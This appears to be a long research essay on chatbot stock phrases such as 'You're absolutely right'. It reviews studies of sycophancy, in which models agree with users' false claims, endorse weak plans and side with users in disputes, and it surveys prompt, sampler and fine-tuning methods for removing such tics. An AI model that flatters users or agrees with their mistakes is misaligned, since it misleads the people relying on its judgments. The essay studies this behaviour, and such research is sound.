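In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle analyzed the acts people perform by speaking, such as asserting, promising, thanking and greeting. Most of these acts have a sincerity condition, a mental state the speaker must have for the act to be sincere. The table applies his scheme to phrases a chatbot might use.

| Phrase | Act | Sincerity condition |
|---|---|---|
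| "You're absolutely right" | Assertion | The speaker believes that the other person is right |
| "Great question" | Assertion, in the form of praise | The speaker believes that the question is good |
| "I'm so sorry to hear that" | Expression of sympathy | The speaker feels sorry |
| "I'll be here for you" | Promise | The speaker intends to be there |
| "Hello" | Greeting | None |

In Searle's account, a speaker can perform a speech act without having the mental state it expresses. Someone who promises without intending to follow through has still made a promise and is responsible for it. A greeting can't be insincere in this sense, because it doesn't express any particular belief or feeling.

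Whether a model can meet these conditions depends on what one thinks goes on inside it. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) call language that implies warmth and closeness "insincere and misleading" when it comes from a model, because models lack understanding and emotion, and they cite Searle in support. Another possible view is that a system with no mental states can't be insincere in the way a liar is, since a liar believes something other than what they say. When a recorded announcement apologizes for a late train, for example, passengers take the apology as coming from the railway company and judge the company by it.

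Repeated expressions of sympathy bother readers because the repetition shows that the sympathy didn't depend on what they had written. This is true whether or not anything felt sorry. The strict view, that a model's sympathy is empty because it can't feel sorry, doesn't explain why repetition matters, since it makes the first expression of sympathy as empty as the thousandth.

A model's assertions are easier to test than its feelings, because a researcher can compare its answers under different conditions. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, distinguishes agreement on matters of opinion from factual sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a claim that it otherwise treats as false. If a model rates an anonymous business plan 3 out of 10 but calls the same plan excellent when the user claims to have written it, its praise conflicts with its rating of the anonymous version. "The model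 doesn't mean it" can then refer to that conflict, whether or not models have beliefs.

No similar comparison would show whether a model feels sympathy. Promises raise a further problem, because the speaker has to be able to keep them. Chinese has a comforting phrase that literally means "catch you", as in catching someone who is falling. A chatbot that only responds to messages can't check on the person the next day, as a friend could, so the phrase would be misleading even if the model had good intentions.

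"Trying to please" normally implies an aim, which the output alone can't establish. "Trained to please" is often accurate, since preference optimization favors answers that people like. If training made an answer more likely for that reason, then pleasing people is part of why the answer exists, much as attracting bees is part of why flowers are colorful. Neither case requires an intention. The developers may have wanted the flattery, or it may be a side effect of rewarding answers that users like.

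### How much praise tells the reader

The complaint about information applies to a model whatever its inner life is like. Suppose that a user thinks their plan is as likely to be good as poor, and then receives praise for it. If an adviser praises a share g of good plans and a share b of poor ones, the probability that the plan is good becomes

g / (g + b)

The following figures are invented. One adviser is selective, and the other is a model that praises nearly everything.

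| | Praises good plans | Praises poor plans | Chance that the plan is good after praise | Chance that the plan is good without praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective adviser | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Effusive model | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

Praise from the adviser raises the user's confidence in a plan from 50% to 80%, while praise from the model raises it to just over 51%. The model's silence is more informative than its praise, but rare. Averaged over praise and silence, the adviser's verdict provides about 0.28 bits of information and the model's about 0.007, roughly a fortieth as much. If the model praised every plan, its praise would provide no information.

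A user who knows how the model behaves gets no useful verdict from it but isn't misled. But a user who treats the model's praise as if it came from the selective adviser will be 80% confident in a plan when the evidence supports only 51%. One person in the Reddit sample had believed strongly in a project because of ChatGPT's encouragement. After learning that other people regarded the flattery as deliberate design, they lost all motivation and gave the project up.

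*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers evidence that many people do make the adjustment. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with a model or didn't, and then chose. The model flattered them and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported their leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after the chat than people who had decided without it. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper (82.3%) had predicted that the model would push people apart.

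Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some slant and discount it. Two other results fit this idea. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. And when the researchers made the model more sycophantic, people's views converged less but still didn't diverge.

However, empty praise doesn't become useful when readers discount it. The rest of the conversation seems to have helped participants instead, since their choices converged more when the model stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Similarly, one Reddit user said they had learned to skip every compliment in ChatGPT's answers and go straight to the content.

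Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a "spoonful of sugar" effect, in which praise makes criticism easier to accept, and found no evidence of it.

### Why human formulas aren't lies

People use stock phrases too. A letter can begin "Dear Sir" even if the writer has never met the recipient and expects to dislike him, and a shop assistant may say "Have a nice day" hundreds of times a week. People don't consider these lies, because both sides know the convention and treat the words as a sign of ordinary respect. "Great question" can also be a formula, since speakers often use it to gain a moment to think.

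Repetition alone doesn't make a phrase insincere, and readers who accept "Happy to help" from a shop assistant should be able to accept it from a chatbot. But "Great question", unlike "Dear Sir", has the form of an assessment, and people often come to a chatbot for an assessment. If a user asks whether their plan is sound, "Great plan" could be either a courtesy or the verdict. Human institutions usually keep the two separate, so an exam candidate won't mistake the examiner's warm greeting for a passing grade. One user in the Reddit sample, who relied on ChatGPT to develop a startup, tested it with deliberately weak business ideas and found that it endorsed them all.

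People also ration their compliments. A lecturer's "great question" tells a student something if one question in ten gets it, but students soon stop believing a lecturer who says it every time. A colleague who says "I'm glad you raised that" may also be held to it, because you can raise it again next week and expect them to remember. A model can produce the same sentence for millions of people without taking on any such obligation, so the sentence is no sign of commitment to any of them.

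In a long programming session, a user may see "You're absolutely right" dozens of times, often just after pointing out a mistake. The phrase can be useful if it signals that the model has accepted the correction and will act on it. It stops being useful if it also appears when the correction was wrong or when the user hadn't corrected anything.

### Do people like the warmth?

If people found stock warmth insincere, one might expect them to prefer answers without it. *HumT DumT* tests this with a measure of how human-like a text sounds. The researchers used GPT-2 to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" and how probable it is after "It said". The score is

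score = ln(probability after "he" or "she" / probability after "it")

"Hello!" gets a positive score, because people say hello far more often than things do. Computer code gets a negative one.

Across five datasets with more than 400,000 examples, the preferred answers scored slightly lower for human-likeness on average than the rejected ones. The difference was largest in PRISM, where the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception. The preferred replies to them were about 3% more human-like, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. It makes sense that people would mind warmth least in a greeting, because a greeting doesn't claim a feeling that the speaker might lack.

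These comparisons can't show that warmth caused the rejections, because a chattier answer may also be longer or less informative. So the researchers trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original's on 500 prompts where the two differed in tone. People showed no clear preference on average, choosing the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%.

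Participants' comments suggest that they disagreed in ways the average doesn't show. Some liked the original because it was friendly and engaging. Others found the plainer answers more concise, so their complaint was about information. One person objected to false feeling, writing, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". Another disliked a model pretending to care about things it couldn't care about.

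The strongest evidence that people welcome validation comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also took the user's side in 51% of disputes where a Reddit community had decided the user was in the wrong.

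They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people talked with a model for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives. Half got a model that validated them and half got one that didn't. Those in the validated group were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Across the experiments, participants often described the validating models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

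This finding is compatible with users' complaints that praise is fake, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues were studying agreement in substance. Their comparison model disapproved of what the user had done. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The result shows that people prefer being told they were right to being told they were wrong, but it doesn't show that they like "You're absolutely right" as an opening.

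One of the other experiments separated the two by varying the manner of the answer as well as its verdict. Some participants read a warm, human-like reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. The manner had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Validation raised moral trust, meaning trust in the model's integrity, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, but combining it with a warm style had an additional effect of −0.57, so the warmth seems to have canceled most of the gain. The confidence interval for the −0.57 runs from −1.14 almost to zero, so the true effect could be much smaller.

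### When flattery costs trust

Sun and Wang (2025) found a similar pattern in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions gave compliments, using a prompt that suggested phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", and two avoided praise. Within each pair, one version adopted the user's opinion and the other kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated whether the model had seemed artificial, insincere or "pretending something just to please its users". The table shows the authenticity scores, from 1 (least authentic) to 7 (most authentic).

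| | Adopts the user's opinion | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user made the model seem less authentic when it also paid compliments, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. Trust followed the same pattern to the extent that it depended on authenticity. A plausible explanation is that people accept praise or agreement alone at face value but look for a motive when they get both.

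However, compliments also raised trust by giving people more of a sense that they were dealing with someone. The interaction in the table is modest (p = 0.033), and participants rated the complimentary versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). The authenticity score combines two complaints, that the model doesn't mean what it says and that it's trying to please, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them bothered people.

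People also lose trust when they catch a model agreeing with their mistakes. Carro gave 100 participants three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with whatever they had said. Participants answered each question, then gave a final answer after a chance to consult the model, which was required for the first question and optional for the others. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

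People who kept using the model didn't always trust it. In the agreeable group, 16 of those who never learned the correct answers followed the model on all three questions, but 15 said afterwards that it was unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them. So people can recognize flattery without knowing the right answer, although scores on a standard trust questionnaire fell significantly only among those who had seen the correct answers.

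Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated, which makes it hard to say whether participants disliked the tone or the substance. Carro also excluded 70 people, some because the model failed to be sycophantic.

The setting probably explains much of the contrast with the study in *Science*. When someone asks when Napoleon died, they want a fact, and a model that repeats their guess is obviously useless. But a person describing a quarrel with a friend has a stake in being right and can't look up the answer, so they can mistake agreement for a considered judgment.

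The amount of flattery matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the extra-sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, with weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. The ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 others the researchers tested, so people may like roughly the amount of validation they already get and become suspicious of more.

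### People who write the same phrases

Sincere praise such as "Great question" can lose much of its value through no fault of the writer, because the reader may wonder whether a model wrote it. Suppose that a colleague is as selective as the adviser in the earlier example, but that half the messages of this kind come from the effusive model and the reader can't tell which. Together, the two sources praise 87.5% of good plans and 55% of poor ones. Praise then raises the reader's estimate that a plan is good from 50% to only 61%, whereas praise known to come from the colleague would raise it to 80%.

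Readers may also wrongly accuse people of using AI. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and warn that such figures don't show how any individual abstract was written. Suppose the true share is 13.5% and a word is 12 times as common in those abstracts as in the rest. An abstract containing the word then has about a 65% chance of having passed through a model. A reader who accused every author who used the word would be wrong about a third of the time.

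Such mistakes probably do the most harm to people whose jobs or schooling taught them to write in set phrases. A customer service agent may have to open with thanks and close with an offer of further help. Someone who learned business English from model letters may know only one polite way to disagree. People like these used such phrases before chatbots did, but a reader looking for signs of AI will find many in their messages.

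Some people change how they write in response, like the recruiter mentioned earlier who edits his own messages because they sound like a chatbot. This takes time and can remove useful words. "You're right" is still the clearest way to concede a point, but a programmer who opens a reply with "You're absolutely right" may now seem to have pasted a colleague's objection into a chatbot, even if they read the objection carefully and changed their mind.

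## Ways to remove a tic, and what replaces it

Developers can't remove a phrase like "You're absolutely right" by hand, because models write millions of answers that nobody checks before users read them. They can instead tell a model not to use the phrase, block it as the model writes, retrain the model to avoid it, or correct the rewards and data that made it common. An instruction takes minutes to add, while a change to rewards or data helps only models trained afterwards.

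### Instructions in the system prompt

OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins was a stopgap that left GPT-5.5 itself unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the lines about goblins from Codex's instructions, for users who wanted to allow Codex to mention them.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. The August 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.1 tells the model not to open with praise for a question, idea or observation, and lists "great", "fascinating" and "profound" among the adjectives to avoid. Models often respond to a user's correction with "You're absolutely right", and the prompt also tells the model to think a correction through before acknowledging it, because users make mistakes too. Neither instruction appears in the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which came out that autumn. Training may have made them unnecessary, but Anthropic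 gives no reason.

These prompts also don't apply to Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A company whose product opens every answer with "Great question" has to write its own instruction to stop it.

A newer prompt, published in English on Anthropic's documentation page *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), tells the model to avoid the individual words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because they "come off as disingenuous". The prompt itself uses "genuinely" in a line about acknowledging someone's bad experience with mental-health care. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes the ban as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style.

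### When naming a phrase backfires

An instruction that names a phrase also adds that phrase to the text the model predicts its answer from. Willison noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt contains an example about a skateboarding axolotl, and wondered whether it would make the model slightly more likely to think of axolotls. People show a similar effect, which psychologists call ironic rebound, when trying not to think of a white bear brings one to mind.

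Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often such bans fail in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give that word, then added an instruction not to use it and sampled 40,000 answers. The following curve fits the results:

probability of using the forbidden word = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

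The model broke the rule in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when P₀ was 0.8 or more. Most failures happened because the instruction didn't lower the word's probability enough. Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered it by an average of 0.90 where it worked and only 0.19 where it failed.

The instruction sometimes backfired, raising the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. This was clearest for words the model had been unlikely to say. Of the 1,004 prompts with a P₀ below 0.2, 62 failed, and in those the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average.

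If tics behave the same way, the two kinds of failure would affect different phrases. "Goblin" is improbable at almost any point in an ordinary explanation, so a ban should usually work, but it could occasionally cause the model to write "goblin" where it otherwise wouldn't have. A habitual opener has a high probability to begin with, so the main risk is that the ban is too weak. Rana's test was also harsher than most real cases because the forbidden word was the correct answer, whereas a model can leave out "Great question" without making the answer worse.

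A ban given at the start of a long session may also lose some of its force. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) placed other text after an instruction not to mention a concept. The concept rebounded immediately after the instruction, and more strongly when the added text was long or related in meaning. Repetitive text helped keep it suppressed.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a milder effect in models' internal activity. When a prompt told the model to suppress a concept, the concept left a weaker trace than if the prompt had simply mentioned it, but a much stronger trace than if the prompt had left it out. This suggests that a developer should ban only phrases the model already overuses, since naming any other phrase makes it more available to the model than leaving it out.

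A prompt can describe a style without naming the unwanted words. Druck told Franzen that asking models to avoid "mannered prose" had worked well in his own writing, though he offered no measurements.

Boggia tested an instruction that did both, telling Claude models to write affirmatively and listing the Italian versions of "not X but Y" to avoid. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus each wrote on four topics in three genres, with and without the instruction, producing 72 texts. The table shows how many corrections the models used per 10,000 words.

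| Genre | Without the instruction | With it | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

Naming the construction in the instruction reduced its use overall. Boggia concludes that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate, which for Italian authors was about 14 uses per 10,000 words in speeches and 12 in essays. That holds only for the average. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the construction completely, while Haiku's rate fell by about half. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used it about 50 times per 10,000 words in essays.

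### Blocking phrases during generation

Sampling software can stop a phrase from appearing at all. The simplest method, token banning, gives a token almost no chance of selection. However, many words consist of several tokens. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token.

The sampler in *Antislop* acts only after a complete banned phrase has appeared. It goes back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

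p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. Before drawing, the sampler discards any token that is much less likely than the leading one, so that the replacement fits the context. If the original token wins again, the sampler lets the phrase stand.

Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the strength s is 0.2. After "The art of", the word "tapestry" has a probability of 99%, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.05%. The penalty divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, to 0.99%. "Mural" is still only a twentieth as likely, so a sampler with a cutoff of one tenth discards it and keeps "tapestry". In a description of a city, where several other words would do, the same penalty would usually remove "tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories and still allowed them when a prompt specifically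 asked for them.

The sampler can also search for patterns with gaps, such as "It's not X, it's Y". It eliminated that pattern from the output of Qwen3-4B, which a list of fixed phrases could not have done.

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase from stories by Gemma 3 12B, and a GPT-5 judge rated the stories slightly higher than the originals. With a list of 8,000 phrases, token banning lowered the score from 68 to 28 out of 100 and left the text repetitive and incoherent. But the sampler is slow, because it may have to go back hundreds of times per answer. It cut output speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000. *Antislop* describes these as worst cases, since few people would need such long lists. The sampler also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which users of ordinary chat apps don't have.

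Boggia tried two methods that need only finished text. Generating six answers and keeping the one with the fewest corrections cut the rate of corrections in Italian from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. Asking the model to rewrite its draft affirmatively cut the rate to zero. Both methods add computation to every answer, though neither requires training.

### Fine-tuning against a list

Training can teach a model to avoid banned phrases without extra computation at run time. *Antislop* does this with final token preference optimization (FTPO), which gets its training data from the sampler. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the token that started the banned phrase, and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara", a name that Gemma 3 12B uses about 85,000 times as often as people do. The alternatives might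 include "Nadia" and "Freya".

FTPO then adjusts the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For an alternative with score y_c and a rejected token with score y_r, the basic loss is

ln(1 + e^(m − (y_c − y_r)))

FTPO gives each alternative token less weight as its lead over the unwanted token approaches a margin, m, and no weight once it reaches that margin. The default value of m is 2, which corresponds to odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favor of the alternative. Two further penalties limit how far scores can move. The penalty on the competing tokens allows some change before it applies, while the penalty on the rest of the vocabulary applies to any change.

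The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using lists of 2,000 and 8,000 patterns. GPT-5 judged writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged stories of about 30,000 tokens.

| Version | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
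| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

DPO removed almost as many patterns with the longer list but did much more damage, probably because it keeps pushing scores apart after the preferred token already scores higher. Relaxing FTPO's own stopping rule had a similar result, raising suppression from 84.5% to 98.2% but lowering writing quality from 67.9 to 19.6. Removing the last few percent of a tic can evidently harm the writing far more than removing the rest.

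FTPO had some drawbacks even at its default settings. With the list of 2,000, Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its final layer and removed just 66% of the patterns. They tested writing only on fiction and used no human judges, although judge models can rate writing differently from readers.

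Boggia first tried to train away "not X but Y" with DPO, using pairs that matched an emphatic sentence, such as "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change", with a plain one about working as a consultant. After training on 570 pairs, a model could rank such pairs correctly, but it used the construction more often on new prompts than before (68.9 times per 10,000 words, up from 60.3). Boggia then used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the plain versions from 797 pairs, which cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7.

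This second version was a LoRA adapter. Because the original weights stay intact, an operator can scale it:

weights in use = original weights + α × adapter

The adapter is off when α is 0 and has its full effect when α is 1. Boggia measured corrections per 10,000 words at five settings.

| α | Oratory | Promotional text | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
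| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

### Calibration or elimination

Boggia argues for matching the human rate in each genre rather than aiming for zero. A correction can help an argument by ruling out a misreading. An emphatic one may suit a keynote speech but grate in a hospital discharge summary. In informal answers, Claude models also seemed to use the figure less than people do, so removing it everywhere would widen that gap.

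The adapter can produce an intermediate rate. At an α of 0.75, the essays had 12.3 corrections per 10,000 words, almost exactly the human figure of 12. Speeches would reach their human figure of 14 at a setting of about 0.4. But a single setting won't suit every genre, and turning the adapter up doesn't always lower the rate, which rose in promotional text at 0.25. Each figure in the table comes from only 12 texts, so some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

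The target is uncertain, partly because the human rate for essays comes from a single 18th-century author, Cesare Beccaria. The counting program also makes errors. If it is as unreliable on these essays as it was on the annotated passages, the true rates are about 2 for people and 10 for the model, and a model calibrated to the raw count would still use the figure about five times as often as people.

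Matching the human frequency also doesn't ensure that each use is appropriate. A model could write 12 corrections per 10,000 words and put every one in the wrong place. Boggia therefore recommends checking that the meaning stays the same and asking people whether each use suits its context, but has not yet reported either check for the adapter. Even appropriate uses at the human rate may bother readers who associate the construction with chatbots. That gives developers a reason to go below that rate, as some appear to have done with em dashes.

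### Correcting the reward and the data

The methods described so far act on a habit the model already has. OpenAI's longer-term remedy for the goblins, removing the reward and filtering the training data, should in principle stop the habit from forming.

A word filter can also remove legitimate text, because it doesn't distinguish metaphorical uses of a word from literal ones. OpenAI had to decide which creatures belonged on its list, and a filter that removed every passage about pigeons would also remove accurate writing about the birds. Correcting the reward is more selective. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' bias toward jargon without deleting any text about technical subjects.

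There is little evidence on how well OpenAI's remedy worked. The company described it in April 2026, before it had released a model trained entirely after the fix. That September, Druck wrote that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 overused the word "goblin". This suggests that the overuse had faded by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but Druck mentions it in passing and gives no counts. Graphite's articles would also be a poor place to check, because people mostly saw the goblins in casual conversation. A convincing test would compare how often the word appears in similar chats with GPT-5.5 and its successors, with no instruction against using it.

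### What takes a tic's place

When a method makes one phrase less likely, other phrases become more likely. Suppose a model describes a city as a "tapestry" 60% of the time, a "mosaic" 25% of the time and a "mix" 15% of the time. If a sampler removes "tapestry" and rescales the others, "mosaic" rises to 62.5%, and one tic replaces another. FTPO can avoid this by spreading the probability over several alternatives, and the retrained Gemma was the model closest to human authors in the family tree described earlier.

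The tics of commercial models change considerably between versions. Graphite followed 11 well-known tells across versions, and Druck reports that their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. GPT-6 Astra uses few em dashes but has a 12-fold excess of corrective framing, and it has slightly more tells than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol writes "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, which writes "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

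Of all the tells that Druck found in either model, 45% appear in both. Each model has about 3,700 tells, so they share about 2,300, and roughly 1,400 of Astra's, or 38%, were not tells in Sol. Some of those will be phrases that merely crossed Graphite's threshold of twice the human rate.

Druck's October 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5.5 show a similar contrast between one famous habit and the rest. Em dashes fell by 99% from Opus 5, and Franzen gives the rates as 2.92 per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5. The number of tells fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. "Is genuinely" fell to 1/26 of its Opus 5 rate, while "can help you" became eight times as common and "is especially helpful" 12 times as common. Opus 5.5 also still has a strong habit of contrastive phrasing, using the pattern "is more than a _ it" 98 times as often as people do.

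Over a longer period, Claude's tells have become fewer as well as different. Graphite counted 3,746 in Opus 4 and 3,059 in Opus 4.6, and the total had fallen by about a third by Opus 5.5. The 11 well-known tells weakened by 53% over the same versions, faster than the rest. Druck told Franzen he guessed that developers were working from a list of familiar complaints, which would explain the difference, but the data can't confirm this. New versions also differ in many other ways, so a phrase that becomes more common as another declines hasn't necessarily replaced it.

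*Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a programmer's blog post, describes a clearer case of substitution. The programmer searched a database of their own coding sessions and found that Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in comments where earlier models had used em dashes. In one session, the programmer switched from Fable to Opus 5 partway through and changed nothing else. Fable's comments contained 11 em dashes. Counting only the dash character would have shown an improvement, although the comments still had the same interruptions. Druck counts a double hyphen as an em dash, so the drop in Opus 5.5 is probably more than a change of symbol.

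Other counts of Opus 5.5 show changes in the same direction. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026) reports LM Arena's analysis of answers from August and September. Em dashes fell from 15.2 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.8 in Opus 5.5, and semicolons from 6.1 to 1.64. Opus 5 therefore used about five times as many em dashes in chat answers as in Graphite's articles, which is another reason to compare versions within a genre. Average sentence length fell from 12.1 words to 10.0, while answers grew from 453 words to 481.

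Removing a famous tic doesn't necessarily make prose sound more natural. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 by the firm Artificial Analysis. The firm asked each model 900 questions with no system prompt, so the tests measured each model's default style. Fable 5.1 averaged 6.4 em dashes per answer, while Fable 5.2 averaged about one for every 20 answers. Fable 5.2's answers were also 43% shorter, but that explains only a small part of the drop.

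Fable 5.2 also became more direct, rising from the 36th to the 86th percentile for giving the answer first, but it fell from the 96th to the 47th for richness of information. In comparisons of naturalness, it had an estimated 25% chance of beating the earlier version. Anthropic hasn't explained which change in training reduced the dashes, so we can't tell whether the same change made the prose less natural.

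## Does removing a tic hide the disposition behind it?

A developer can stop a model from writing "You're absolutely right" and still leave it as ready as before to agree with users who are wrong. Wu and colleagues warn that ban lists can change a model's words without changing its judgments. Such a model might be worse than one with an obvious tic, because users would find the remaining flattery harder to notice. The argument has three premises:

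1. The phrase expresses a disposition, such as a tendency to agree too readily.
2. Suppressing the phrase leaves the disposition as it was.
3. Users, testers or developers rely on the phrase to notice the disposition.

Removing a tic hides a disposition only if there is one behind the tic, the removal leaves it intact, and people can't find it in other ways. If the removal also weakens the disposition, it is at least a partial cure.

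### What might lie behind three tics

The argument hardly applies to "delve". A model that writes "examine" instead gives the reader the same answer, and nothing in the research on the word's origin suggests that the model tends to treat readers in a particular way. "Delve" could be part of a wider habit of making ordinary findings sound important, and removing one word wouldn't end that habit. But the word was never a good sign of inflated claims, since it can just as easily introduce a modest one.

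The argument that removing a tic hides the disposition behind it fits "You're absolutely right" best. The phrase is sycophantic when the user is wrong. When the user is right, it may be a sound judgment expressed effusively, and when the user has only typed "Yes please", it's an empty habit. A count of the phrase mixes all three cases, so it doesn't establish whether a model gives in to users or resists them.

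"Goblin" doesn't express a disposition toward the user either, but it led OpenAI to a fault in training. If the company had simply banned the word when complaints began, it might never have looked for the reward that favored the word. That reward and any less noticeable effects it had would have remained. So a ban can also hide evidence about how a model was trained, though this matters much less once the developer has found the cause.

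How much a ban hides also depends on who is checking. Banning a phrase through an instruction or the sampler leaves the model unchanged, so the developer can lift the ban and count the phrase again, while most users can't. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the developer needs a copy saved beforehand to see what the habit looked like.

### Praise and agreement inside the model

The first premise is that effusive phrases are a symptom of a tendency to agree. Flattery and agreement may be separate in a model, though they often go together in people. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared three behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions, such as one where the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made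 no claim, so ignorance couldn't explain its agreement with a wrong answer.

To find how a model represents a behavior, they recorded its internal activity on answers with and without that behavior and subtracted one average from the other:

direction = average activity with the behavior − average activity without it

In the main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for true agreement (with a right answer) and false agreement (with a wrong one) were almost identical in the early layers. Their cosine similarity was about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. By layer 25, it had fallen to 0.07, so the model represented the two differently even though in both cases it only repeats what the user said. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

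The researchers then changed the model's behavior by adding a multiple of one direction to its activations as it answered. The table shows the average effects across layers, in percentage points. The last column gives the largest change in either of the two behaviors they weren't trying to affect.

| Model | Direction added | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
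| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation was weakest for praise in Llama, where the intended effect was still about five times as large as the side effect. The researchers could still detect both kinds of agreement after removing the praise directions from a model's activity.

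This supports the second premise but weakens the first. If praise and false agreement are separate, a developer could train a model to stop praising people without making it less likely to accept their mistakes. But then the praise was never a direct sign that the model accepts mistakes. Praise could still be a useful warning if the two usually occur together in commercial models, for instance because the same raters rewarded both.

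The evidence on praise is also more artificial than the evidence on agreement. The researchers inserted exaggerated compliments such as "You are fantastic" into the answers and did not ask whether any were deserved. They also tested agreement in more natural conversations, but found no comparable benchmark for praise. "You're absolutely right" doesn't fit neatly into either category because it both praises and agrees.

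An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that training a model on a tic may also change the disposition behind it. To make models sycophantic, the researchers fine-tuned them to praise users who had proposed a correct solution, then measured how often the models confirmed incorrect ones. After training under the "Playful mentor" prompt, a model confirmed wrong solutions 26 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. However, the user was right in every training example, so the model may have learned to confirm any solution, regardless of the praise. The playful prompt may also have made the model more agreeable even before training.

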